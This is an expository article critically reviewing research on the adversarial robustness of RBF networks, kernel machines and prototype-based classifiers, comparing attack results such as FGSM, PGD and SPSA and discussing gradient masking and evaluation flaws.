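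The missed 3s are a serious problem for images. If a thin pen stroke shifts by a few pixels, it barely overlaps its old position, and the image moves a long way in ℓ2 although the digit is the same. The paper concedes that RBF units are not invariant to any significant transformation and so cannot generalise very well. It argues for the comparison but does not measure precision or recall for either kind of unit. The deep RBF networks that were meant to combine the two strengths proved hard to train.

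### What rejection could achieve

Low confidence helps only if the system can reject inputs, and someone must then decide what happens to rejected inputs. A spam filter that does not label a message must still deliver it, block it or pass it to a person.

The published averages put bounds on how well a confidence threshold could have worked. Suppose the system rejects every digit with confidence below 10%. Confidence on the mistakes averages 1.2%, so at most 12% of them can reach the threshold, and at most 6.6% of the attacked digits would get a wrong label that the system accepts. Confidence on the clean digits averages 60.6% and can't exceed 100%, so the same threshold could reject anywhere from none of them to 44%. The paper doesn't give the distribution of confidences needed to narrow that range.

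These limits apply only to FGSM, which is a weak test of this model. FGSM takes only one step, and it aims to raise the loss on the correct label, which it can do just by moving the digit away from the centre of its own class. This tends to leave the digit far from every centre, where confidence is low. An attacker who knew about the threshold would instead move the digit towards the centre of another class. This is easy to do by following the gradient of the logarithm of the unit's output, as in the gradient-quotient attack.

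### The distance to a confident mistake

The distance such an attacker has to move depends on the kernel width. If a unit has centre μ and output exp(−‖x − μ‖²/2σ²), and the system accepts a label only when the output is at least t, then it accepts the unit's class inside a ball around μ with radius σ√(2 ln(1/t)), which is 1.18σ for t = 0.5. An attacker who starts at distance 10 from μ therefore has to move at least 10 − 1.18σ.

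Now suppose that the starting point is itself the centre of the correct class, whose unit has the same width. The label flips halfway between the two centres, after a move of 5:

| σ | Confidence where the label flips | Move needed for 50% confidence | Confidence for a genuine input 4 from its centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004% | 8.8 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 7.6 | 13.5% |
| 3 | 24.9% | 6.5 | 41.1% |
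| 4 | 45.8% | 5.3 | 60.7% |

With a narrower kernel, the attacker must change the input more to cause a confident mistake, but the boundary between the classes does not move. With one unit of equal width per class, the boundaries are flat, so the network gives the same labels as a linear classifier and differs only in its confidence. The 2014 network's boundaries could curve if β differed between classes, but Goodfellow and colleagues found a strong linear component in its behaviour.

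As the last column shows, only the widest kernel accepts a genuine input 4 from its centre at a threshold of 50%. Lowering the threshold for the narrower kernels would admit that input, but it would also enlarge the ball that the attacker has to reach. To accept genuine inputs up to 4 from their centre, the system needs a ball with a radius of at least 4, so the attacker never has to move more than 6. Rejection then raises the distance from 5 to 6 at best, whatever the kernel width. If genuine inputs all lay within 1 of their centre, rejection could raise the distance to 9.

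Rejection is most useful when each class forms a tight cluster with wide gaps between clusters. Raw pixels don't generally have this structure, which is a good reason to put a deep network in front of the RBF units.

### Noise images

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested their models on 10,000 images of random noise, which belong to no class. They counted an error whenever a model assigned any digit a probability above 50%.

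| Model | Error on noise images | Average confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, softmax output | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network, independent outputs | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | 0% | none made |

The difference is real, but the test is easy for an RBF network. Each pixel of noise had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a noise image lies on average at least 28 from any centre in ℓ2. The largest possible distance between two valid MNIST images is also 28, and reaching it requires both to be pure black and white and one to be the negative of the other. Any unit narrow enough to tell digits apart will output almost zero at that distance.

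The same contrast holds in theory. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that, under a mild condition, a network of rectified linear units becomes arbitrarily confident far from the training data in almost any direction. It also proves that an RBF network's confidence there approaches an even split between the classes. This makes RBF units attractive for detecting inputs unlike the training data, and *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) applies them to that task. But an adversarial example lies close to a genuine input, where neither theorem applies.

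A classifier that assigns no class to random noise can also still be fooled by an attack that starts from noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network until it made no errors on noise images, but a single gradient step from a noise image fooled it. They don't report the same test for the RBF network.

### Deep RBF networks with rejection

Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, revived an idea from LeNet5, a 1998 digit recogniser that compared learned features with a stored pattern for each class. Their network first turns the image x into ten features, f(x), and then computes a distance for each class k:

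dₖ(x) = ‖Aₖᵀf(x) + bₖ‖ₚᵖ.

The network learns Aₖ and bₖ along with the features. Training pulls each image towards its own class and pushes it at least a set distance from the others. The network picks the class with the smallest distance, but rejects the image if that distance exceeds a threshold T.

Without rejection, the best version labelled 99.2% of MNIST test digits correctly, slightly more than an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) with the same feature layers. Habib Zadeh and colleagues then lowered T until accuracy, with rejected digits counted as errors, fell to 98% or 95%. They attacked the first 100 test images, aiming at each of the nine wrong digits. The table shows how many of the nine an attack reached on average. The last column gives the average ℓ2 change in the successful iterative attacks, converted from the paper's per-pixel figures. "Noise" means that training included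 images with random noise added.

| Model | Clean accuracy | One-step FGSM | Iterative FGSM | ℓ2 change, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.1% | 1.80 | 1.03 | 1.4 |
| CNN, noise | 99.1% | 2.18 | 1.16 | 2.9 |
| Deep RBF | 98% | 0.79 | 3.93 | 4.9 |
| Deep RBF | 95% | 0.36 | 1.09 | 5.0 |
| Deep RBF, noise | 98% | 0.48 | 0.76 | 6.0 |
| Deep RBF, noise | 95% | 0.15 | 0.03 | 6.4 |

The third row shows how misleading a one-step attack can be. FGSM caused fewer than one wrong digit per image, while the iterative version caused nearly four, far more than on the CNN. But the iterative version needed much larger changes to the image, and the paper doesn't compare success rates with changes capped at the same size. The CNN figures also look unreliable, because the iterative attack did worse than a single step on both CNNs, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list.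 The paper used the default settings of an attack library, which may not have suited either model.

A stronger attack, L-BFGS, searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. Habib Zadeh and colleagues say that the attack can often find such a change, even on the deep RBF network. The average change was 2.0 for the deep RBF network at the 98% setting and 1.4 for the CNN. With noise in training, the averages were 3.2 and 2.1. This suggests that the deep RBF network was about one and a half times as hard to fool, a much smaller advantage than most of the FGSM figures imply.

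Even this estimate is unreliable. Without noise, tightening the threshold from the 98% setting to the 95% setting reduced the average change from 2.0 to 1.8. But the network was the same, and a tighter threshold can only shrink the regions that an attacker is trying to reach, so the true distances cannot have fallen. Either the two averages cover different sets of successful attacks or L-BFGS missed smaller changes.

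Habib Zadeh and colleagues add that many of the altered images looked like the digit the attack targeted, and that some might fool a person. If so, the network's label may be reasonable, and calling the image an adversarial example is too harsh. Their evidence is a small selection of pictures.

They also ran L-BFGS from images of grey noise. When the training data contained no noise, an average change of 1.1 was enough to make the deep RBF network accept a noise image as a chosen digit, compared with 0.5 for the CNN. That is a smaller change than the same attack needed to turn one genuine digit into another. Training with noise raised the figure to 2.5. A network can therefore reject nearly all random noise and still accept noise that someone has altered slightly.

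Attacks that only try to remove the correct label usually ended in the rejected region, and the paper counts these as failures, which is fair if rejection is harmless. But these attacks ignore the threshold T, so they are a poor test of a system that relies on it. A suitable attack would reduce the distance to one wrong class until it fell below T, repeat this for each of the nine wrong classes, and keep the smallest change that worked.

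### Units that follow the largest difference

A stronger claim than low confidence on mistakes is that the labels themselves stay correct. De Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, makes this claim for a network without rejection. Its units, called RBFI units, use the largest scaled difference from the centre instead of the straight-line distance:

exp(−maxᵢ (uᵢ(xᵢ − wᵢ))²).

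Here w is the centre, and the scaling factor uᵢ sets how much feature i matters. Since only the largest difference counts, an attacker gains nothing from adding up tiny changes to many pixels. If every weight or scaling factor is 1, changing each of 784 pixels by a tiny ε shifts a linear unit by up to 784ε, an ordinary Gaussian unit by up to 24ε and an RBFI unit by up to 0.86ε. (The paper prints the last factor as (2/e)u² where it should be √(2/e)u, but its figures for whole networks fit the correct formula.)

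The output of an RBFI unit is nearly flat away from its centre, so ordinary gradient descent trains these networks badly. De Alfaro replaced the true derivative of e⁻ᶻ, which is −e⁻ᶻ, with −1/√(1 + z), which approaches zero much more slowly. He also let the update include features whose differences are close to the largest. He uses the resulting "pseudogradient" only in training, and the network still computes its outputs with the original formula.

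With four layers and ε = 0.3 in ℓ∞, the networks kept the following accuracy on MNIST:

| Units | Clean | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified linear | 98.6% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 67.4% |
| Sigmoid | 96.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 38.8% |
| RBFI | 97.0% | 94.9% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

The PGD column undermines the result. PGD used 100 steps and 20 random starts but left the rectified linear network with 67.4% accuracy, whereas a single FGSM step left it with 2.0%. An attack that misses so many errors on a network this easy to fool can't establish that the RBF network has few. De Alfaro suggests that FGSM explores the budget better because it moves every pixel by the full amount, whereas this version of PGD concentrated on the pixels with the largest gradients. That is plausible, but explaining why the attack was weak doesn't make the 93.3% more trustworthy.

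De Alfaro recognises that gradient masking is possible. He writes that the gradient near valid inputs is probably a poor guide to where adversarial examples lie, and that even noise is a better adversary than FGSM. His figures show the opposite at ε = 0.3, where accuracy was 96.2% under noise and lower under FGSM. He therefore used PGD with random starts, which still depends on the gradient after the first point. The paper describes no gradient-free attack and no attack transferred from another network. Following the pseudogradient would be another obvious check, since he designed it to give a useful direction where the true gradient vanishes.

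The paper's theory doesn't establish robustness either. Its bound for the trained RBFI network allows an output to change by up to 43.7ε, which is 13 at ε = 0.3, although the outputs only range from 0 to 1. De Alfaro accepts that these bounds do not measure robustness. The units are insensitive to many tiny changes, but the attacker was allowed changes of 0.3. When a scaling factor is 3, the maximum de Alfaro allowed, a change of that size to a single pixel can lower a unit's output from 1 to 0.44.

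### Distance-based output layers in 2025 and 2026

More recent work mostly keeps an ordinary deep network and changes only the last layer, which compares features with a prototype for each class. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) describes such methods as naturally able to reject unfamiliar inputs but often less accurate than standard classifiers. It combines them with adversarial training.

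*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) shows why a prototype layer might need that help. The nearest-neighbour guarantee of (d₂ − d₁)/2 also holds in feature space, where d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the input's features to the nearest correct and nearest wrong prototypes. But the attacker changes the image, and the network may turn a tiny change there into a huge change in the features. If the network stretches distances around that input by a factor of at most L, the guarantee in input space is (d₂ − d₁)/(2L). In an unconstrained network, L can be so large that this guarantee is useless.

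Khan and colleagues trained networks with and without a penalty on stretching, froze them, and compared a linear layer, a linear SVM and a prototype layer on top. On MNIST, all the models without the penalty, including the one with prototypes, essentially collapsed under PGD at ε = 0.20. Prototypes combined with the penalty kept about 52.9% accuracy. The penalty is based on how far the features move when random noise is added to a training image. Random noise seldom points in the direction of greatest stretch, so Khan and colleagues call the robustness empirical, not certified.

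Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, is more optimistic about the output layer itself, arguing that when the features move, a distance to a prototype changes by a smaller percentage than a linear score does. This doesn't show which classifier is easier to fool, because the label depends on the differences between class scores. For example, adding 1,000 to every linear score would make the percentage changes tiny without changing any label.

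Wang's experiments are more informative than this argument. They start from adversarially trained networks and replace the last layer with a hybrid that measures distances to prototypes built partly from the original layer's predictions. The hybrid raised robust accuracy by 0.4 to 5.6 points. In the strongest CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. A plain distance layer lowered one ImageNet model's robust accuracy from 58.3% to 55.1%.

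The hybrid layer masks gradients, and Wang tested for this more thoroughly than the 2018 papers did. Wang transferred attacks from the original classifier and from a smoothed copy of the hybrid, and added an attack that uses no gradients. An earlier design, which relied entirely on the original layer's predictions, had looked robust only because it masked gradients.

Wang's gains and the collapse that Khan and colleagues observed are compatible. Adversarial training probably limits how far an attacker can move the features, so the distances that a distance-based layer relies on remain informative. On an ordinary network, the attacker can move the features almost anywhere, including right next to the wrong prototype, where even a system that can reject inputs would accept the wrong label.

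## Measured robustness of linear, kernel and neural classifiers

Direct comparisons of linear and Gaussian-kernel SVMs have not shown either to be clearly more robust. Han and Rubinstein's quotient attack fooled both with changes of about the same size. According to Yadav and colleagues, T. T. Wang's 2021 master's thesis at MIT also found that neither kind is robust. Kernel classifiers have been more robust than neural networks in comparisons, but their advantage depends on the dataset and the attack budget. It is largest for a model that nobody has attacked thoroughly.

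### Linear and Gaussian SVMs on the same tasks

In *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients* (2021), Wu, Hu and Gu attacked linear and Gaussian SVMs on the same pairs of classes, including cars and trucks in CIFAR-10 and 0s and 4s in an enlarged version of MNIST. They trained one Gaussian SVM in the ordinary way, and the linear SVM and other Gaussian SVMs adversarially.

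FGSM and PGD had a budget of 8/255. The C&W attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that works. ZOO sees only the classifier's confidence and estimates the gradient from that. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the better of two adversarially trained Gaussian SVMs:

| Task | Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD | C&W | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and trucks | Gaussian, ordinary | 75.7 | 65.1 | 63.3 | 47.3 | 52.8 |
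| Cars and trucks | Linear, adversarial | 73.7 | 70.0 | 60.4 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Cars and trucks | Gaussian, adversarial | 75.3 | 74.0 | 66.0 | 50.6 | 53.7 |
| 0s and 4s | Gaussian, ordinary | 99.5 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 89.4 | 91.9 |
| 0s and 4s | Linear, adversarial | 98.4 | 97.6 | 98.8 | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| 0s and 4s | Gaussian, adversarial | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 95.0 | 94.7 |

On cars and trucks, the ordinary Gaussian SVM did better than the adversarially trained linear SVM under PGD but worse under FGSM. On the digits, it did worse under PGD but better under FGSM. Adversarial training gave the linear SVM an advantage, so an ordinary linear SVM might have done worse.

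Some of the linear results are also hard to believe. A correctly run FGSM finds the worst ℓ∞ change to a linear classifier, so PGD with the same budget can at best match it. Yet on cars and trucks PGD brought accuracy down to 60.4%, while FGSM left it at 70.0%. On the digits, accuracy under PGD was slightly higher than on clean images. C&W has no built-in budget and the paper doesn't state one, so a working attack should have brought accuracy close to zero. Accuracy on the digits instead stayed between 87% and 95%.

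Wu and colleagues tuned the penalty C and the step size of their training algorithm but do not report the kernel width, so their results can't show whether a narrower kernel would have helped.

### Matching the classifier to the attack

Which classifier is more robust also depends on how the attacker can change the input. Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, argue that matching the regulariser (the part of training that keeps the weights small) to the expected attack makes a linear classifier much more secure.

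For a linear classifier, if the size of a perturbation is the total absolute change to all features, ‖δ‖₁, the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary has size |f(x)|/‖w‖∞, where ‖w‖∞ is the largest absolute weight. The attacker achieves this minimum by changing only the feature with that weight, so the attack is sparse.

Suppose a spam filter's features record whether each word is present (1) or absent (0), and a spam message has a score of 4. If one of its words has a weight of 4, removing that word brings the message to the decision boundary. If no weight exceeds 0.5, the spammer has to change at least eight words. A standard SVM penalises ‖w‖₂, which protects against changes measured in ℓ2. To resist sparse attacks, training should penalise the largest weight instead, so that the classifier relies on many features rather than a few.

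In *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Russu (2017) reports that sparse attacks on handwritten 8s and 9s were less effective against an SVM that penalised the largest weight. Dense attacks, which change many pixels slightly, were less effective against the standard SVM. He notes that the blur left by a dense attack is harder for people to spot than the speckles left by a sparse one.

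Russu and colleagues also call the choice of kernel crucial for nonlinear classifiers. The norm inside the kernel can matter, for example. Suppose that a training example has 784 features, all at 0, and that other genuine examples of its class have every feature at 0.1. A Gaussian kernel uses ℓ2 distance, so the region around the training example needs a radius of 2.8 to include them. A Laplacian kernel with ℓ1 distance needs a radius of 78.4. An attacker who starts at the training example and can raise features to 1 must change 8 features to leave the Gaussian region and 79 to leave the Laplacian one. The Laplacian region is much harder to leave with a sparse attack, but a dense attack that raises every feature equally leaves either region after an ℓ2 change of 2.8.

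Spammers and malware writers want their samples to be classified as legitimate, so the defender benefits if the decision boundary encloses the legitimate class. Russu and colleagues found that penalising one kind of error more than the other, or varying some kernel parameters, can produce boundaries that enclose the legitimate data better. Their experiments on spam and malicious PDF files supported this analysis.

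A tighter boundary around legitimate files also risks rejecting more of them. Russu's thesis accounts for this by measuring how much malware each classifier catches when it wrongly flags 1% of legitimate files. This is a fair test for a malware detector, but it covers only attacks that disguise malware as legitimate files. A classifier that does well on it could still have low robust accuracy, which also falls when an attacker can turn legitimate inputs into false alarms.

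### Kernel machines against neural networks

Yadav and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2026, mostly on three sets of 28 × 28 greyscale images with ten classes each: FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (an extended version of MNIST). They trained kernel ridge regression, kernel SVMs and kernel logistic regression, each with Gaussian and Laplacian kernels.

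The neural networks were a fully connected network, a small convolutional network called LeNet-5 and a much larger one called WideResNet-28-10. Yadav and colleagues also trained the fully connected network and LeNet-5 adversarially. They did not include a linear classifier, so the study can't show whether kernel classifiers are more robust than linear ones. A linear classifier's exact robust accuracy is also easy to calculate, so including one would have shown how close the attacks' estimates come to the true figure.

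Each type of model was tuned for the highest clean accuracy on a validation set. The search for ridge regression and the SVM covered eight kernel widths from 0.05 to 6 and several regularisation strengths. The search for logistic regression covered four widths from 0.5 to 4 and several learning rates. Most practitioners would tune this way, and it avoids favouring kernels that happen to resist the attack. But the chosen width can differ between models, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect.

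They ran PGD for 100 steps, each a tenth of the budget. They also ran AutoPGD, a version that adjusts its own step size, and kept the lower of the two robust accuracies. They did not run the other attacks in AutoAttack, a standard collection that includes AutoPGD. PGD and AutoPGD follow the gradient of the same loss, so both can fail for the same reason.

The table gives accuracy in per cent under PGD, with the budget in ℓ∞:

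| Model | Fashion, clean | Fashion, 8/255 | Fashion, 20/255 | KMNIST, clean | KMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 |
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6 | 50.7 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0 | 69.1 | 34.8 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3 | 66.3 | 30.4 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 |
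| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2 | 73.0 | 48.2 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 |

On FashionMNIST, the kernel machines are clearly more robust than the neural networks. At a perturbation of 8/255, every kernel machine keeps at least 50% accuracy, while LeNet keeps 27% and WideResNet almost none. The kernel machines are about as accurate as LeNet on clean data, so their robustness isn't simply a result of much lower clean accuracy.

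On KMNIST, the ranking of the classifiers depends on the perturbation budget. At 8/255, both neural networks are ahead of all four kernel machines in the table. At 20/255, the three Laplacian models overtake LeNet, but the Gaussian SVM is still behind it. QMNIST shows a similar reversal. At 8/255, WideResNet scores 98.3%, Laplacian ridge regression 96.5% and LeNet 96.4%. At 20/255, Laplacian ridge regression leads with 89.6%, followed by LeNet with 79.7% and WideResNet with 75.9%.

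Yadav and colleagues say that kernel machines degrade more gracefully and, more generally, that they are more robust. The first claim fits these figures better. Going by these figures, the WideResNet is the best choice for someone who expects only small changes to KMNIST characters.

They also split each dataset into 45 two-class tasks, one for every pair of classes. The largest gap they highlight is on FashionMNIST classes 0 and 8 at a budget of 20/255, where Gaussian logistic regression was 70.3 percentage points more accurate than the fully connected network. As the budget grew, kernel machines were more robust in most of the tasks.

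The Laplacian SVM was more robust than the Gaussian SVM on FashionMNIST and, at larger perturbation budgets, on KMNIST. The gradient of a Laplacian kernel shrinks more slowly with distance and does not vanish at the training points, so PGD is less likely to stall. The Laplacian results are therefore somewhat better evidence that the decision boundary is far from the data.

### The KMNIST result at 40/255

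The most striking result in the study is for logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel. On KMNIST at a budget of 40/255, it keeps 73.4% accuracy, far more than the other kernel machines and neural networks in this table, two of which were adversarially trained:

| Model | Robust accuracy on KMNIST at 40/255 |
|---|---|
| Gaussian logistic regression | 73.4% |
| LeNet, adversarially trained | 28.0% |
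| Fully connected network, adversarially trained | 20.1% |
| Gaussian SVM | 16.2% or 3.9% |
| Gaussian ridge regression | 12.5% |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 12.5% |
| Laplacian SVM | 11.4% |
| LeNet | 4.1% |
| WideResNet | under 0.1% |

Yadav and colleagues give two accuracy figures for the Gaussian SVM, 16.2% in their text and 3.89% in a table of results under PGD, and do not explain the difference. The Gaussian SVM is about four times as accurate as an ordinary LeNet at this budget if the higher figure is right, but only about as accurate if the lower one is.

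The Gaussian kernel can't fully explain logistic regression's 73.4%, because the SVM and ridge regression models use it too and keep at most 16.2%. The three models differ in their training loss and may differ in kernel width and in how strongly training smoothed the score. Logistic regression also tends to have lower clean accuracy. On FashionMNIST, the Gaussian version is correct on 87.0% of clean images, compared with 89.6% for the Gaussian SVM. Under attack at 8/255, it keeps 72.3%, compared with the SVM's 50.7%. Giving up 2.6 points of clean accuracy to gain 21.6 points under attack would be a good trade if the attack found nearly all the errors.

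The comparison also puts the adversarially trained networks at a disadvantage. Yadav and colleagues trained these networks on KMNIST against changes of up to 16/255, then tested them at 40/255, two and a half times as large. Adversarial training usually helps most against changes close in size to those used in training. A network trained at 40/255 might have kept much more than 28%, but it might also have lost some clean accuracy.

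It isn't clear how much of the 73.4% reflects real robustness. Changing every pixel by 40/255 moves an image an ℓ2 distance of 4.4, or between 1.1 and 8.8 times the four kernel widths tried. At σ = 2, the width later chosen for the adversarially trained logistic regression, two images a distance of 8 apart have a similarity of 0.0003. An image may therefore have to cross a region where its score is nearly flat before examples of another class have much effect on it.

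Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for neural networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines, but they consider this unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth loss surfaces. However, a loss surface can be smooth and still give an attacker no useful direction. Elsewhere, they suggest that the advantage of kernel machines might come from "a flatter loss landscape for the adversary to climb out of". If so, part of the advantage could be gradient masking.

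The largest budget in the study was 55/255, or about 0.22. Raising it to 0.5 would be a quick way to test PGD. An attacker could then turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be right on more than 10% of images from ten equally common classes. If accuracy under PGD stayed well above 10%, the attack would be missing errors.

### What the gradient-free checks can detect

Yadav and colleagues did look for gradient masking, using an attack called SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). It needs only the value of the loss L. At each step, it picks a random list Δ of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel, and compares the loss a small distance α either side of the current input x:

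ĝ = [L(x + αΔ) − L(x − αΔ)]Δ/(2α).

SPSA estimates the gradient, and averaging over several random lists makes the estimate more accurate. Yadav and colleagues used 16 lists for most models and 32 for logistic regression, with α between 0.0001 and 0.001. They reasoned that if SPSA finds fewer errors than PGD, the model's gradients are not masked.

SPSA exposed one group of models. Random-feature classifiers replace the kernel with thousands of randomly chosen waves, which makes them faster to run on large datasets. The first row of the table shows one with a Laplacian kernel, which looks robust under PGD but collapses under SPSA. All figures are accuracies in per cent, at a budget of 20/255:

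| Model | Data | Clean | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian random features | KMNIST | 89.4 | 81.1 | 8.6 |
| Gaussian SVM | KMNIST | 93.1 | 49.5 | 83.4 |
| Gaussian SVM | FashionMNIST | 89.6 | 8.3 | 50.2 |
| Laplacian SVM | KMNIST | 90.5 | 60.4 | 83.7 |
| Laplacian logistic regression | KMNIST | 92.3 | 62.6 | 76.6 |
| Gaussian logistic regression, adversarial | KMNIST | 88.4 | 82.4 | 85.2 |

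At 40/255, the same Laplacian random-feature model kept 71.2% under PGD, almost as much as Gaussian logistic regression, but only 8.1% under SPSA. Yadav and colleagues attribute the drop to how these models sample their frequencies. A Laplacian kernel draws them from a distribution that often produces extremely large values, which adds fine ripples to the score. The gradient then reflects the ripples rather than the overall trend.

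The one-feature score f(x) = −x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) shows how SPSA avoids this problem. The score falls steadily as x rises, apart from ripples no higher than 0.001. But its slope, −1 + 10 cos(10,000x), is positive, and so has the wrong sign, at about 47% of points. SPSA with α = 0.001 compares points several ripples apart, and its slope estimate is always between −1.54 and −0.46, which is the correct sign.

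A narrow Gaussian kernel causes the opposite problem by making the score too flat, which leaves SPSA with as little slope to follow as PGD. The SPSA runs were also weak because each step was mostly noise. With 784 pixels, the estimated gradient has a cosine with the true gradient of only about 0.14 using 16 random lists and about 0.2 using 32, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. On the Gaussian SVM for KMNIST at 40/255, SPSA left accuracy at 58.9%, whereas PGD reduced it to 3.9%.

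SPSA missed most of the errors that PGD found, so it could easily have missed others that PGD also missed. Its weaker results confirm that these models' gradients are useful to some extent, but don't show that PGD came close to the worst case. The SPSA results for Gaussian logistic regression cover FashionMNIST and QMNIST but not KMNIST, where the model did best.

PGD and SPSA gave almost the same result against the adversarially trained logistic regression at 20/255. This could mean that the model is robust, or that its score is so flat that neither attack could make progress. The Boundary Attack, or changes computed on another model, would help distinguish these explanations, but Yadav and colleagues report only PGD, AutoPGD and SPSA on images.

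Random features with a Gaussian kernel showed no sign of ripples. With 50,000 features on FashionMNIST at 8/255, accuracy was 42.9% under PGD and 49.2% under SPSA. These models became steadily more robust as the number of features grew, although earlier theoretical work had suggested that a large number would make them less robust. Yadav and colleagues suspect that one of that theory's assumptions is too pessimistic.

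### Distances for individual images

Yadav and colleagues also estimated each image's distance to a model's decision boundary as the smallest budget at which their attack worked. To compare models, they divided the estimate for Gaussian logistic regression by the estimate for another model on the same image.

The comparison used 388 test images from FashionMNIST, 423 from KMNIST and 479 from QMNIST. In all three sets, the median image had to be changed more before logistic regression misclassified it than before either adversarially trained network did. On KMNIST, the change was nearly twice as large. For most images, ordinary kernel ridge regression was harder to attack than the ordinary fully connected network.

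Unlike a single average, these comparisons show that the advantage doesn't come from a few unusually secure images. But each measured distance is only an upper bound on the true distance. If the true distances are equal, but PGD finds nearly the smallest change that fools the network and one twice as large as necessary for the kernel machine, the measured ratio will be about 2. Testing more images would not correct this error, because it comes from the attack.

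### Colour photographs and tables

Kernel machines had a much smaller advantage on colour photographs. Yadav and colleagues tested only five pairs of classes from CIFAR-10: aeroplanes and frogs, aeroplanes and horses, cars and cats, deer and trucks, and dogs and ships. Every pair consists of an animal and a vehicle, which are probably easier to tell apart than cats and dogs or cars and trucks.

In four of the five pairs, kernel machines were more robust than the fully connected network, by up to 4 percentage points. LeNet performed about as well as the kernel machines against ℓ2 attacks and better against ℓ∞ attacks. These results contradict the paper's claim in the same part that kernel machines were consistently more robust than both kinds of network on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from photographs, Laplacian ridge regression was about as robust as the fully connected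 network.

Yadav and colleagues also tested three datasets in which each input is a row of a table. An attacker can't change such rows freely, because some columns hold categories and some combinations of values make no sense. They used an attack called CaFA, which learns rules from the data, alters a row and then adjusts it to satisfy the rules. The models include a recursive feature machine, a kernel classifier that learns which features matter. The table shows accuracy in per cent after the final adjustment, for three budgets:

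| Data | Model | Clean | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Neural network | 94.8 | 42.0 | 38.1 | 31.5 |
| Phishing | Kernel ridge regression | 92.6 | 31.1 | 36.8 | 32.2 |
| Phishing | Recursive feature machine | 95.2 | 63.5 | 56.4 | 41.8 |
| Bank Marketing | Neural network | 87.8 | 84.3 | 80.8 | 64.6 |
| Bank Marketing | Kernel ridge regression | 89.7 | 85.7 | 85.6 | 85.9 |
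| Bank Marketing | Recursive feature machine | 89.7 | 75.0 | 66.2 | 70.8 |
| Adult | Neural network | 84.3 | 64.2 | 61.3 | 60.0 |
| Adult | Kernel ridge regression | 72.4 | 51.2 | 45.4 | 40.0 |
| Adult | Recursive feature machine | 80.8 | 38.0 | 33.7 | 30.4 |

On the Adult census data, the neural network was more robust than both kernel models at every budget. Ridge regression was less accurate than the network by 11.9 points on clean data, 13.0 points at the smallest budget and 20 points at the largest. The recursive feature machine fit the clean data almost as well as the network but lost more than half its accuracy at the smallest budget, so poor clean accuracy doesn't explain its lower robustness.

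Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust on the other two datasets, Phishing and Bank Marketing, but neither kernel model beat the neural network on both. The recursive feature machine did best on Phishing, where ridge regression was worse than the neural network at two of the three budgets. Ridge regression did best on Bank Marketing, where the recursive feature machine was worse than the neural network at the two smaller budgets.

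These accuracies cover only the altered rows that satisfied the rules, and that set can change with the budget. This probably explains why ridge regression on Phishing seems to improve as the attacker's budget rises from 0.01 to 0.03. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, so small differences in this table mean little.

### Adversarial training of kernel classifiers

Adversarial training requires finding the worst change to every training input, which is difficult when the boundary is curved. Wu and colleagues avoid this search by letting the adversary move the point φ(x) in feature space, where the classifier is linear. If ρ is the feature-space radius that matches the input budget, the worst hinge loss should be max(0, 1 − yf(x) + ρ‖g‖). Both their formula and their training algorithm have a minus sign before ρ‖g‖, which would mean that the adversary's move lowers the loss.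 If their code has the same sign, training against an adversary can't explain their gains, such as the rise from 63.3% to 66.0% under PGD on cars and trucks.

Ribeiro and colleagues use the same idea with the correct sign, though for regression. On their abalone data, they allowed an attacker to change every feature by up to 0.1. Ordinary kernel ridge regression then had an R² of −0.16, which is worse than always predicting the average. Training with a feature-space radius of 0.01 raised this to 0.18, and a radius of 0.1 raised it to 0.30. Training directly on altered inputs raised it only to −0.11 at best. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise.

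Yadav and colleagues propose a method that works in the input space. When the training loss is logistic and the ℓ∞ budget ε is small, the worst loss is at most about the ordinary loss plus ε‖∇f(x)‖₁, so they add this gradient term as a penalty at every training point. On KMNIST, the resulting Gaussian-kernel logistic regression had 88.4% clean accuracy and 82.4% accuracy under PGD at 20/255. Training took about 24 hours, compared with about 30 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression and 12 to 15 minutes for the adversarially trained networks.

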